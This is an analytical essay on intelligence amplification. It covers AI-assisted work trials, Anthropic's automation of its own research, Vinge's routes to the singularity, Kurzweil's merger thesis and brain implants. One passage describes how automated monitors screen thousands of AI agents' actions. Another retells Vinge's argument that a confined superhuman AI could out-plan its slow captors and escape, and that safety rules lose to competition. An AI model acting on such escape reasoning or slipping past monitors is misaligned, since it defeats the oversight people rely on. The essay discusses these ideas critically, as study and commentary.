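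Later trials with doctors did use a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave fifty physicians difficult cases and let half of them consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who had only the usual references. In a 2025 trial by much of the same team, on managing patients after diagnosis, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Although both trials used written cases and a model from 2023, their results are consistent with the finding by Vaccaro's team that a person can gain from a machine without adding much to what the machine would achieve alone.

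### When the help goes away

Someone who performs better with a tool may be learning from it or just depending on it, and removing the tool can show which. Bastani and colleagues did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their books and notes. A second group also had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used hints written by teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

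During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, the pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had worked without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. Many pupils using GPT Base had simply asked for answers, and only about half the answers it gave were correct.

These pupils mostly failed to acquire a skill, though the result is sometimes described as lost skill. The tutor version shows that design can prevent most of the harm, but it brought no lasting benefit despite the huge gain during practice. A smaller experiment found something similar in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards,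 against 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the work. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code.

There is weaker evidence that experts lose an ability they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to highlight suspicious growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else might have changed over those months and caused the drop.

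None of this would have surprised Engelbart, who made training part of the system. Thinking less well without the tool may be acceptable if the tool will always be available, just as few people now regret being slow at long division. It is less acceptable when the person's job is to check the tool.

### Programmers, the group Engelbart chose first

Software is the best place to look for Engelbart's feedback loop, because the people who use the tools also build them. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company gave a randomly chosen group access to an assistant that suggests code. Developers with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Less experienced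 developers gained more.

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) got a very different result with experts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited sixteen developers who had worked on their projects for years, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 real tasks. Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

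That study is a poor guide to current tools, as METR has said. When METR repeated the exercise with later models, developers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to join a study in which they might have to work without AI, and others did not submit the tasks for which they most wanted it.

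The more durable lesson from 2025 is how badly people judge their own speed. METR (2026) designed a survey with separate questions about how much faster AI makes people and how much more value they produce. The two can differ if AI makes it easy to write software that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Programmers' tools have improved, but the field experiments don't show whether each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner.

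### When assistance becomes replacement

The companies that build AI are where that loop would appear first. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI:

- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
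- **AL3:** AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI "leads", which means that it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works fully autonomously, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at a level where AI collaborates or leads, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

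AL3 sounds much like Licklider's symbiosis, while AL4 is nearer to his humanly extended machine because the person mostly watches. But "leads" overstates the AI's role when a human still chooses the task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same distinction, saying that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals. Setting goals was the first task on Licklider's list for humans, and machines now at least share most of the others.

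The figure is uncertain because Anthropic was measuring its own work, using an index it built from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise from February is probably more informative than the level, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

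How much attention the supervising human can give also matters. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, so the numbers don't measure how carefully researchers check the results they asked for, but they do show that people already delegate much of the monitoring. Code review still depends on people, and The Decoder, citing Amdahl's law, reports that it has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

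METR, an outside organization, worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and its findings appear in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR warns that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, and so may exaggerate the improvement.

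Most of that speed-up apparently came from AI assisting researchers. Researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, although METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. If these accounts are right, a laboratory can double its pace with people still involved, as Engelbart hoped, so progress can speed up before research is fully automated.

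Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Still, a twelvefold individual gain is not necessarily inconsistent with a twofold overall gain. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work that sets the overall pace went twelve times faster and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about twice as fast. The 55% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

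A controlled experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI would be much better, and The Decoder reports that METR considers one hard to organise but extremely informative. Meanwhile, the public has to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains more broadly that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

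Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes AI that replaces researchers from AI that speeds up research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, explains that the policy's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing these employees. The next day it disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

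The timing of the doubling is disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. The filing is little help to outsiders judging the November decision, because Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

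## Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, 1993

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to end when machines could think on their own. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, thought the partnership alone might produce a superhuman mind. He argued this in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA helped sponsor. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes a column in *Omni* magazine ten years earlier as his first "in-print fling" at the singularity.

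Vinge used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than ours. Without them, he expected progress to bring only a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb.

### Four routes and one shared condition

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a slightly revised version of the symposium paper, lists four ways in which science might get there:

1. **An awakened computer.** Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
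2. **An awakened network.** A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
3. **An intimate interface.** People become so closely connected to computers that they can reasonably count as superhuman.
4. **Improved biology.** Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The network route differs from the other three because the combined system of millions of people and machines could become more intelligent without any single member having to become smarter. Vinge was unsure what it would mean for the network to wake up, and in notes he later added to the essay, he asked whether it would be self-aware at all.

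Vinge wrote that the first three routes depend on better computer hardware. In the annotated version (Vinge 2013, in *Technological Singularity*), he added that the fourth does too, "in an indirect way". He didn't explain the remark, but he probably meant that biologists need computers to make sense of their data.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes, any one of which would be enough. Their shared need for better hardware weakens that reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has a 30% chance of success. If the four are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Now suppose that hardware has a 50% chance of improving enough, that every route fails if it doesn't, and that each independently has a 60% chance if it does. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴),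 or about 49%. If the hardware does improve enough, having four routes instead of one raises the chance of success from 60% to about 97%. As of 2010, Vinge thought that hardware was still on track.

### Amplification with hardly any biology

Vinge pointed out that people who talk of creating superhuman minds usually imagine an AI project. He called the contrasting approach intelligence amplification, or IA, and in 1993 he used the term for the second and third routes, computer networks and human-computer interfaces. In his view, any improvement in people's ability to find and share information was, "in some sense", an increase over natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

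Vinge gives biology one line in his list and says almost nothing more about it. He comes closest to developing the idea when he proposes experiments on animal embryos, but these are meant to build a better interface between brains and computers. Connecting a computer to an adult brain is hard because the brain's wiring is already in place. If the computer were connected while the brain was forming, the brain might grow around the connection, and the animal might end up with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". He expects no success in the first years.

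Biology's place changed in his later lists. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, treats bioscience as one of two ways to achieve IA. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay that lists bioscience as a separate scenario again. His notes for a talk to AI researchers (Vinge, 2010) leave it out.

| Year | Routes | Place of biology |
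|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Computer, network, interface, biology | Fourth route, outside IA |
| 2005 | AI, the Internet, fine-grained distributed systems, IA | One form of IA |
| 2008 | AI, IA, biomedical, the Internet, Digital Gaia | A separate scenario |
| 2010 | AI, IA, networks plus humanity, Digital Gaia | Not on the list |

Vinge uses "Digital Gaia" to mean a world so full of small networked processors and sensors that the network amounts to a superhuman being. In 2010 he granted that biological life has its virtues, but said that for amplification it "doesn't have legs". He seems to have meant that living tissue leaves little room for improvement. He said something similar about networks, in which there can never be more than a few billion people but the machines have much more room to grow.

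### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge thought it "very likely" that intelligence amplification (IA) was a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. A person already has vision, language and common sense that an engineer can build on. Someone building an AI would first have to figure out what human beings are, and then build a machine that reproduces all of it.

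Vinge offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural, for something new growing out of something that already worked. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to something more primitive that grew as crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together and benefit each other, is a great driving force in evolution.

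The weak point is the claim that AI researchers must understand the human mind before they can build its equal. Companies built language models without that understanding, by training large networks on text and finding out afterwards what the networks could do. Vinge partly foresaw this when he imagined that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". If researchers can reach superhuman intelligence this way, they don't need a theory of what people are, and IA loses much of its head start.

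IA has a version of the same problem. An ordinary screen requires no knowledge of neurons, but Vinge admitted that a fast connection to the visual system would require knowledge of its fine-scale architecture and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. The brain already works, but nobody designed it to be extended, so an engineer has to understand more about it as the interface gets closer to it.

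### What he wanted people to build

Most of Vinge's proposed projects were ordinary computer science with a different aim. One was to create displays and controls that would let a person's intuition help steer searches that people usually leave to machines, such as hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making repeated small improvements.

Another was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, in the hope that this would do for IA what letting computers compete had done for AI. He later discovered that Good had suggested such teams in 1965, and had also suggested that human-machine partnerships might be an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine. Such teams eventually competed, and for a while they beat chess computers.

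He also complained that decision-support programs were too much like oracles. The program gave the user information, but the user had no good way to guide the program. Many of the experiments that Vaccaro's team later pooled had this defect.

Vinge proposed software that would make a team more effective than its individual members, partly by separating what people know from their egos. He called such a team a "combination organism". He intended the software for teams with a shared task, and warned that in politics it would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.

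Vinge thought the Internet was moving fastest of the projects on his list. In the original symposium paper, he says it might bring about the singularity before any of the others. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if the people who maintained them couldn't ask this "group mind" for help. Engelbart had also wanted to augment groups as well as individuals, but he didn't expect the result to become a mind in its own right.

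### The doubt about safety

An alternative to AI mattered to Vinge because he thought nobody could prevent AI or contain it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. To show why locking up the machine wouldn't work, he asked us to imagine being prisoners in our own homes, with captors who think a million times more slowly than we do. One minute for them would be nearly two years for us, so we could plan an escape before they finished a conversation. He also thought strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version.

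Vinge thought people had some choice only over how the process began. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. He had hoped that IA would be a "clearly safer" way to begin, since it lets people take part in the change themselves. By the end of his list of projects he had given up that hope, and was sure only that the projects might give people more options.

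One of Vinge's informal reviewers had objected that intelligence amplification for individuals creates a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that there was reason to fear its members, because millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, even in a world where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a "kernel based on fang and talon". Making everyone more intelligent together, through the Internet, avoids creating an elite, but he noted that this too can look like a nightmare.

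In his 2005 talk, Vinge credited the argument to a friend, Mike Gannis, who said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the back of their brains. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted all of this except Gannis's choice of himself.

An engineer who builds a mind from nothing has to supply its motives and may get them badly wrong, but the mind doesn't automatically inherit the engineer's aggression. An amplified person keeps the motives that evolution supplied and gains more power to act on them. The danger is that amplification can succeed completely and still leave human nature unchanged. David Pearce shares the worry about inherited aggression and looks to biology for a cure, but Vinge doesn't propose one.

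In 2010 Vinge described amplification with an idea borrowed from the novelist David Brin, who had imagined the computer as a "neo-neocortex", an extra layer of brain that supplies processing power while the organic part supplies desires and goals. This may reassure people who worry that machines will take over, but not those who worry about what humans want, because the aggressive, organic part still sets the goals.

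Vinge's comparison doesn't establish that AI is the safer route, and he qualified it with "might possibly". A mind without inherited aggression wouldn't necessarily have any goodwill towards people, and it could harm them while pursuing something else. Language models also don't fit his contrast well. They have no ancestors that fought for food or mates, but they learned from the writing of people, who do, so it's hard to say how far they were built from scratch.

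### Competition without death

Vinge (1996) looks for a way around the problem in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, arguing that evolution doesn't have to mean that one creature succeeds by destroying another. Bacteria compete and consume each other, but they also exchange genes across a very wide range of types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. He compares bacteria to a library that has been accumulating answers for four billion years. His other example is business corporations, which win and lose, but few people die as a result, and what the losers knew can survive.

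Vinge expected minds after the singularity to compete more like bacteria and corporations. They would share what they knew over fast connections, merge to work on a hard problem, and split into smaller minds when that was more efficient. But bacteria and corporations can do this because the boundaries between one self and another are weak. A person, unlike a bankrupt company, might object to being absorbed by a rival. Vinge conceded that such a world would still be frightening, because it undermines the idea of a lasting self. On this account, people could escape the deadly part of human nature only by losing another part that most of them value. Bernal's linked brains would have had to accept a similar loss.

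The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors and treat unaltered people kindly. This has a similar drawback, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, while one that grew enough might feel little kinship with the person it used to be. People who begin amplifying their intelligence may therefore not recognise themselves in the result.

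### Fast and slow transitions

Vinge later addressed the danger mostly in terms of speed. In his notes to the essay, he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or more. People could do little about a hard takeoff once it started. He thought the worst kind might come from an arms race between two states, with humans surrendering all judgment in the last few hours.

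Vinge told his 2005 audience that IA could help make the transition soft. Researchers with amplified minds might keep up with events as the runaway approached and so have some control over it, even if they couldn't slow it down. He made two suggestions for dealing with human aggression. Governments should encourage public research on IA, since they can't ban secret military research on it, and as many people as possible should benefit, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any individual. Spreading the benefits also answers the complaint about a sinister elite, but it doesn't reduce the aggression that everyone shares.

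In 2010 Vinge observed that many enthusiasts found IA safe and comforting because they thought people who were becoming more intelligent would be able to follow what was happening. He replied that abrupt, extreme IA would not be "especially safe", because humans are naturally bloody-minded. But he added that IA "could proceed in a gradual way", and implied that this would be safer without saying why. A plausible reason is that laws and customs would have time to adjust, and no small group would get far ahead of everyone else.

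Vinge doubted that gradual amplification would have time to help before something else overtook it. In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". He drew on how fast malicious software spreads and how much faster early humans could change things than other animals could. Neither comparison is strong evidence about AI research. But if he was right, a slow and careful programme of amplification could be going well and still become irrelevant within a day.

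### The forecast in 2026

Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising superhuman machines within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his range largely on the trend in hardware. At a workshop in August 1992 that he cites, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about twenty years, in 2012, and the second in about sixty-six, in 2058.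 Vinge's range is close to the majority view, and would have been far too early if the second minority was right about neurons.

Vinge never changed the dates. He called them reasonable in 2003 and kept them in his 2010 talk. Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quotes him as saying that he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030", and that humankind may become the only animal to have worked out how to "outsource its cognition". But the 1993 essay also contains a narrower forecast, that greater than human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without such an intelligence arriving, so only the wider range, which runs to 2030, is still open.

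Whether Vinge is right by the end of 2030 depends on what counts as the singularity. In 2010 he described it as the creation of beings, or our becoming beings, who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". Excellent exam results don't meet that standard. He believed in 1993 that a person with a workstation could already get perfect scores, yet the earliest date he set for the singularity was 2005. By his 2010 description, it had not happened by late 2026, when Anthropic still described its models as far behind skilled people at choosing research goals.

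Leaving aside whether any computer is awake, Vinge's first route, the awakened computer, has advanced furthest, since AI now does a substantial share of the research used to build its successors. Computer networks haven't woken up, but the internet supplied much of the text used to train language models, so the second route has partly contributed to the first. Smartphones let people use computers away from a desk, as Vinge wanted, but direct connections to the brain are still used mainly by people with paralysis. Biological enhancement has not yet produced anyone whose intelligence is beyond the normal human range.

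On present evidence, Vinge was wrong that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building superhuman AI, though he was right that progress in each would help the other, since the most advanced AI apparently still speeds up research mostly by amplifying people.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) also described what failure would look like: an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to exploit better hardware, large projects collapse, and manufacturers stop improving their chips because nobody needs better ones. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so going from a million units of computing power to a trillion would merely double what software can do. One symptom he listed was that writing software would remain a job for software engineers. The spread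 of AI that writes code counts against this, though it doesn't show that progress will continue to the superhuman level.

So far the transition looks more like Vinge's soft takeoff. In 2005 he said that in a soft takeoff people might not agree on when it began or ended, and in 2026 researchers at METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI had already doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. But he also said that a hard takeoff would come without obvious precursors, so a gradual start doesn't rule one out.

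## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, and the brain implants built since

Vinge treated better biology and closer connections to computers as separate routes to superhuman intelligence, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil treated them as successive steps. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that people would first use biotechnology to keep their bodies healthy, then put devices in their brains, and finally do most of their thinking with those devices. If he is right, nobody has to choose between improving humans and building machines, because the improved humans will be largely machine. Surgeons have since put implants into the brains of dozens of people, so an early part of this sequence can now be checked.

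### From healthier bodies to mostly artificial minds

Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because each stage produces better methods for creating the next. He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he points out that the main body plans of animals took tens of millions of years to appear, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few years. The physicist Theodore Modis objects that real growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he expects a new one to take over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the dates he predicts depend on each successor arriving in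 time.

The 2005 book describes three overlapping revolutions. In the first, advances in genetics cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that people can maintain their bodies indefinitely. In the second, nanotechnology supplies microscopic robots, or nanobots, that repair the body from inside and add artificial parts to the brain. The third, which Kurzweil calls robotics, is the arrival of AI at or above the human level, and he expects it to matter most. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects nanobots in the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud.

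A mind can become mostly artificial in this way without losing any brain tissue. Suppose the artificial part does 1% of a person's thinking and doubles in capacity every year, while the biological part stays the same. In about thirteen years, the artificial part would be doing 99% of the thinking, because raising the ratio between them from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, takes a little over thirteen doublings. The yearly doubling is only an illustration, and more computing capacity doesn't necessarily bring an equal increase in useful thought.

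Kurzweil gives several reasons for calling the result human. One is that our species has always tried to go beyond its limits, so a being that continues to do so keeps what is most distinctive about us. This test is very permissive, because an independent, self-improving AI built by people would pass it as easily as a person with an implant. He also argues that the new intelligence will come out of human civilisation and continue to represent it. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether any particular person survives. To argue that individuals can survive, he relies on the idea that a person is a pattern. The matter in our bodies changes all the time and we remain the same people, so he thinks we could also survive the gradual replacement of neurons by electronics.

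### Smart's objection to the biological stage

The futurist John Smart shares Kurzweil's belief in accelerating technology but thinks Kurzweil is too optimistic about biology. In The Futurist's *Technology and Human Enhancement* (2006), Smart expects biotechnology to bring people up to the natural limits of human capacity but sees no sign that it will take them further. Biology, he writes, is "far too frail, slow, complex, and well defended", by its molecular machinery and by social custom. He adds that by the time people can substantially improve their biology, they probably won't want to, because more powerful technology will be available.

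Smart's argument is therefore partly about relative speed. Even if biotechnology could eventually produce much better humans, machines would reach that level first and make the achievement less interesting. Twenty years later, he looks right about the order. AI has improved greatly, while nobody has yet used biotechnology to raise a person above the natural human range.

This weakens Kurzweil's case less than it might seem to, because he wants biotechnology mainly for health and long life, and people with ordinary, healthy brains could still adopt implants. But an implant has to go into the same frail, complicated tissue that Smart describes and keep working there for years. If that frailty and complexity make biology hard to improve, they may also make it hard to merge with machines.

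### The end point: a mind without a human body

Gradual replacement eventually leads to whole brain emulation, in which a computer runs a model of one particular brain. Researchers would have to record the brain's structure in enough detail, work out how each part behaves, and run the model on a powerful enough computer. Kurzweil expected the technology by 2040, though he thought most people would reach it through more and more implants rather than a single scan. Bernal's mechanised people gave up their bodies but at first kept a living brain. An emulated person would have neither, although a robot or a simulated world could provide a substitute body.

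Nobody knows how much detail about a brain is needed to reproduce a person. Kurzweil estimated that a working model of a human brain would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second, but that uploading a particular person could need up to 10¹⁹, with 10¹⁸ bits of memory. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) get a much smaller figure for memory by counting only the connections between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and recording the strength of each in 5 bits would take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. Kurzweil's estimate is two thousand times larger because he leaves room for other features of the brain. If some of those features matter, 50 terabytes would not be enough to reproduce the person.

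Brain scanning is also far behind Kurzweil's schedule. He predicted that nanobots would scan the brain from inside during the 2020s, but no such nanobots exist. The neuroscientist David Linden thinks the brain has too little free space for them to move around. He also accuses Kurzweil of confusing the collection of biological data with insight into it. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the connections change as an animal learns.

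Emulation also raises a problem for the idea that a person is a pattern. If a scan left the original person alive, two individuals would have the same pattern, and they could not both be the person who walked into the laboratory. Replacing the brain gradually avoids this duplication, but it could produce exactly the same machine as scanning would.

### What implants do now

A brain-computer interface lets a computer read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Musk's company, Neuralink, gave its first implant to Noland Arbaugh on 28 January 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software translates it into cursor movements. Arbaugh has been paralysed from the neck down since 2016,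 and before the implant he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

Arbaugh's implant sends commands from his brain to a computer, but if he asks a chatbot a question, he still has to read or listen to the answer. This is more modest than Vance's description, in which Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". In Vinge's terms, the implant is an early version of the intimate interface, but so far only for output.

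Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a French account based on the company's publications. The company says that an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several participants have reached that range. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes a more recent update in which the company claims a new performance record, but gives no figure for it.

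By November 2026 more than thirty people had taken part, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin what the company calls its first "pivotal" trial, though not to sell the device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) explains that the trial will test safety and effectiveness in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

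The best evidence that an implant can work in ordinary life comes from BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that a man with ALS used a speech implant independently for two years and was able to work full time. The system decodes his attempts to speak. The Executive Brief's *UC Davis proves an ALS brain implant can speak with 99% accuracy* reports an average speed of 56 words a minute and a total of nearly 2 million words over more than 3,800 hours. That is only about nine words per minute of use, presumably because he spent most of the time listening, reading or thinking.

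In a March 2026 BrainGate study that Live in the Future describes, a man with tetraplegia typed 22 words a minute by imagining that he was tapping the keys of an ordinary keyboard, with errors in 1.6% of words. Able-bodied people of his age average 27.3 words a minute on a smartphone. Neuralink reports a faster 40 words a minute, but that is the company's own figure for its fastest typing, while BrainGate's result comes from a journal article.

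Synchron, one of Neuralink's commercial rivals, places its device in a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Another American rival, Paradromics, claims in *Think Fast* that its Connexus device achieves more than 200 bits per second, over twenty times the rate that Neuralink first reported. But this benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, and nobody has communicated at that speed. Paradromics warns that results on it "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

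Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, is at a much earlier stage. It launched in January 2026 as a research company with $252 million in funding, but without a device to compare with Neuralink's on speed. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue, and that it thinks about the work "in decades rather than years".

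Existing devices that need no surgery are far from the high bandwidth that Merge wants. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people managed less than 0.5 bits per second with a headband called Brainfingers, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse. Neuralink uses a much higher figure for the mouse, perhaps because the tests differ. An implant that matches Neuralink's baseline might therefore look better or worse on another test.

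### Keeping up with AI

The founders give different reasons for building these devices. Zheng and Meister quote Musk as wanting people to be "symbiotic with AI". He says that "we have a bandwidth problem" because communicating through our fingers is too slow. His argument assumes that the brain could communicate faster than the body allows.

Altman wrote in a 2017 post that the merge between people and machines had already begun, with phones, search engines and social media. He called a merge probably the best outcome available, because he expected humans and AI to come into conflict if they remained separate. According to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, he has said that he would not have anything implanted in his head but dreams of thinking a question and having ChatGPT answer it.

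Matt Angle of Paradromics is more sceptical about using implants to transcend human limits. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he suggests that the mind limits the body, and jokes that our thinking may be the best thing to replace. His company aims to restore people's experience and control, though he also expects applications outside medicine.

So far the trials show restored function. An implant that lets a paralysed person use a computer again would help someone with working hands far less, because the cursor moves about as well as it would with a mouse and text arrives more slowly than speech. To show enhancement beyond the normal range, a trial would have to compare healthy people using an implant with the same people using a keyboard, a mouse and their voices. Current participants can't provide that comparison. UNIAN reports that Neuralink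 hopes to start giving implants to healthy people by 2030 and to let them communicate with chatbots faster than they could speak.

The same is true of devices that send signals into the brain or eye. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that, after decades of effort, all patients with electrical implants in the retina remained legally blind. In a trial that Holz and colleagues published in 2025, a chip under the retina helped most participants read letters again, but their sight was still far below normal.

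### How many bits a person produces

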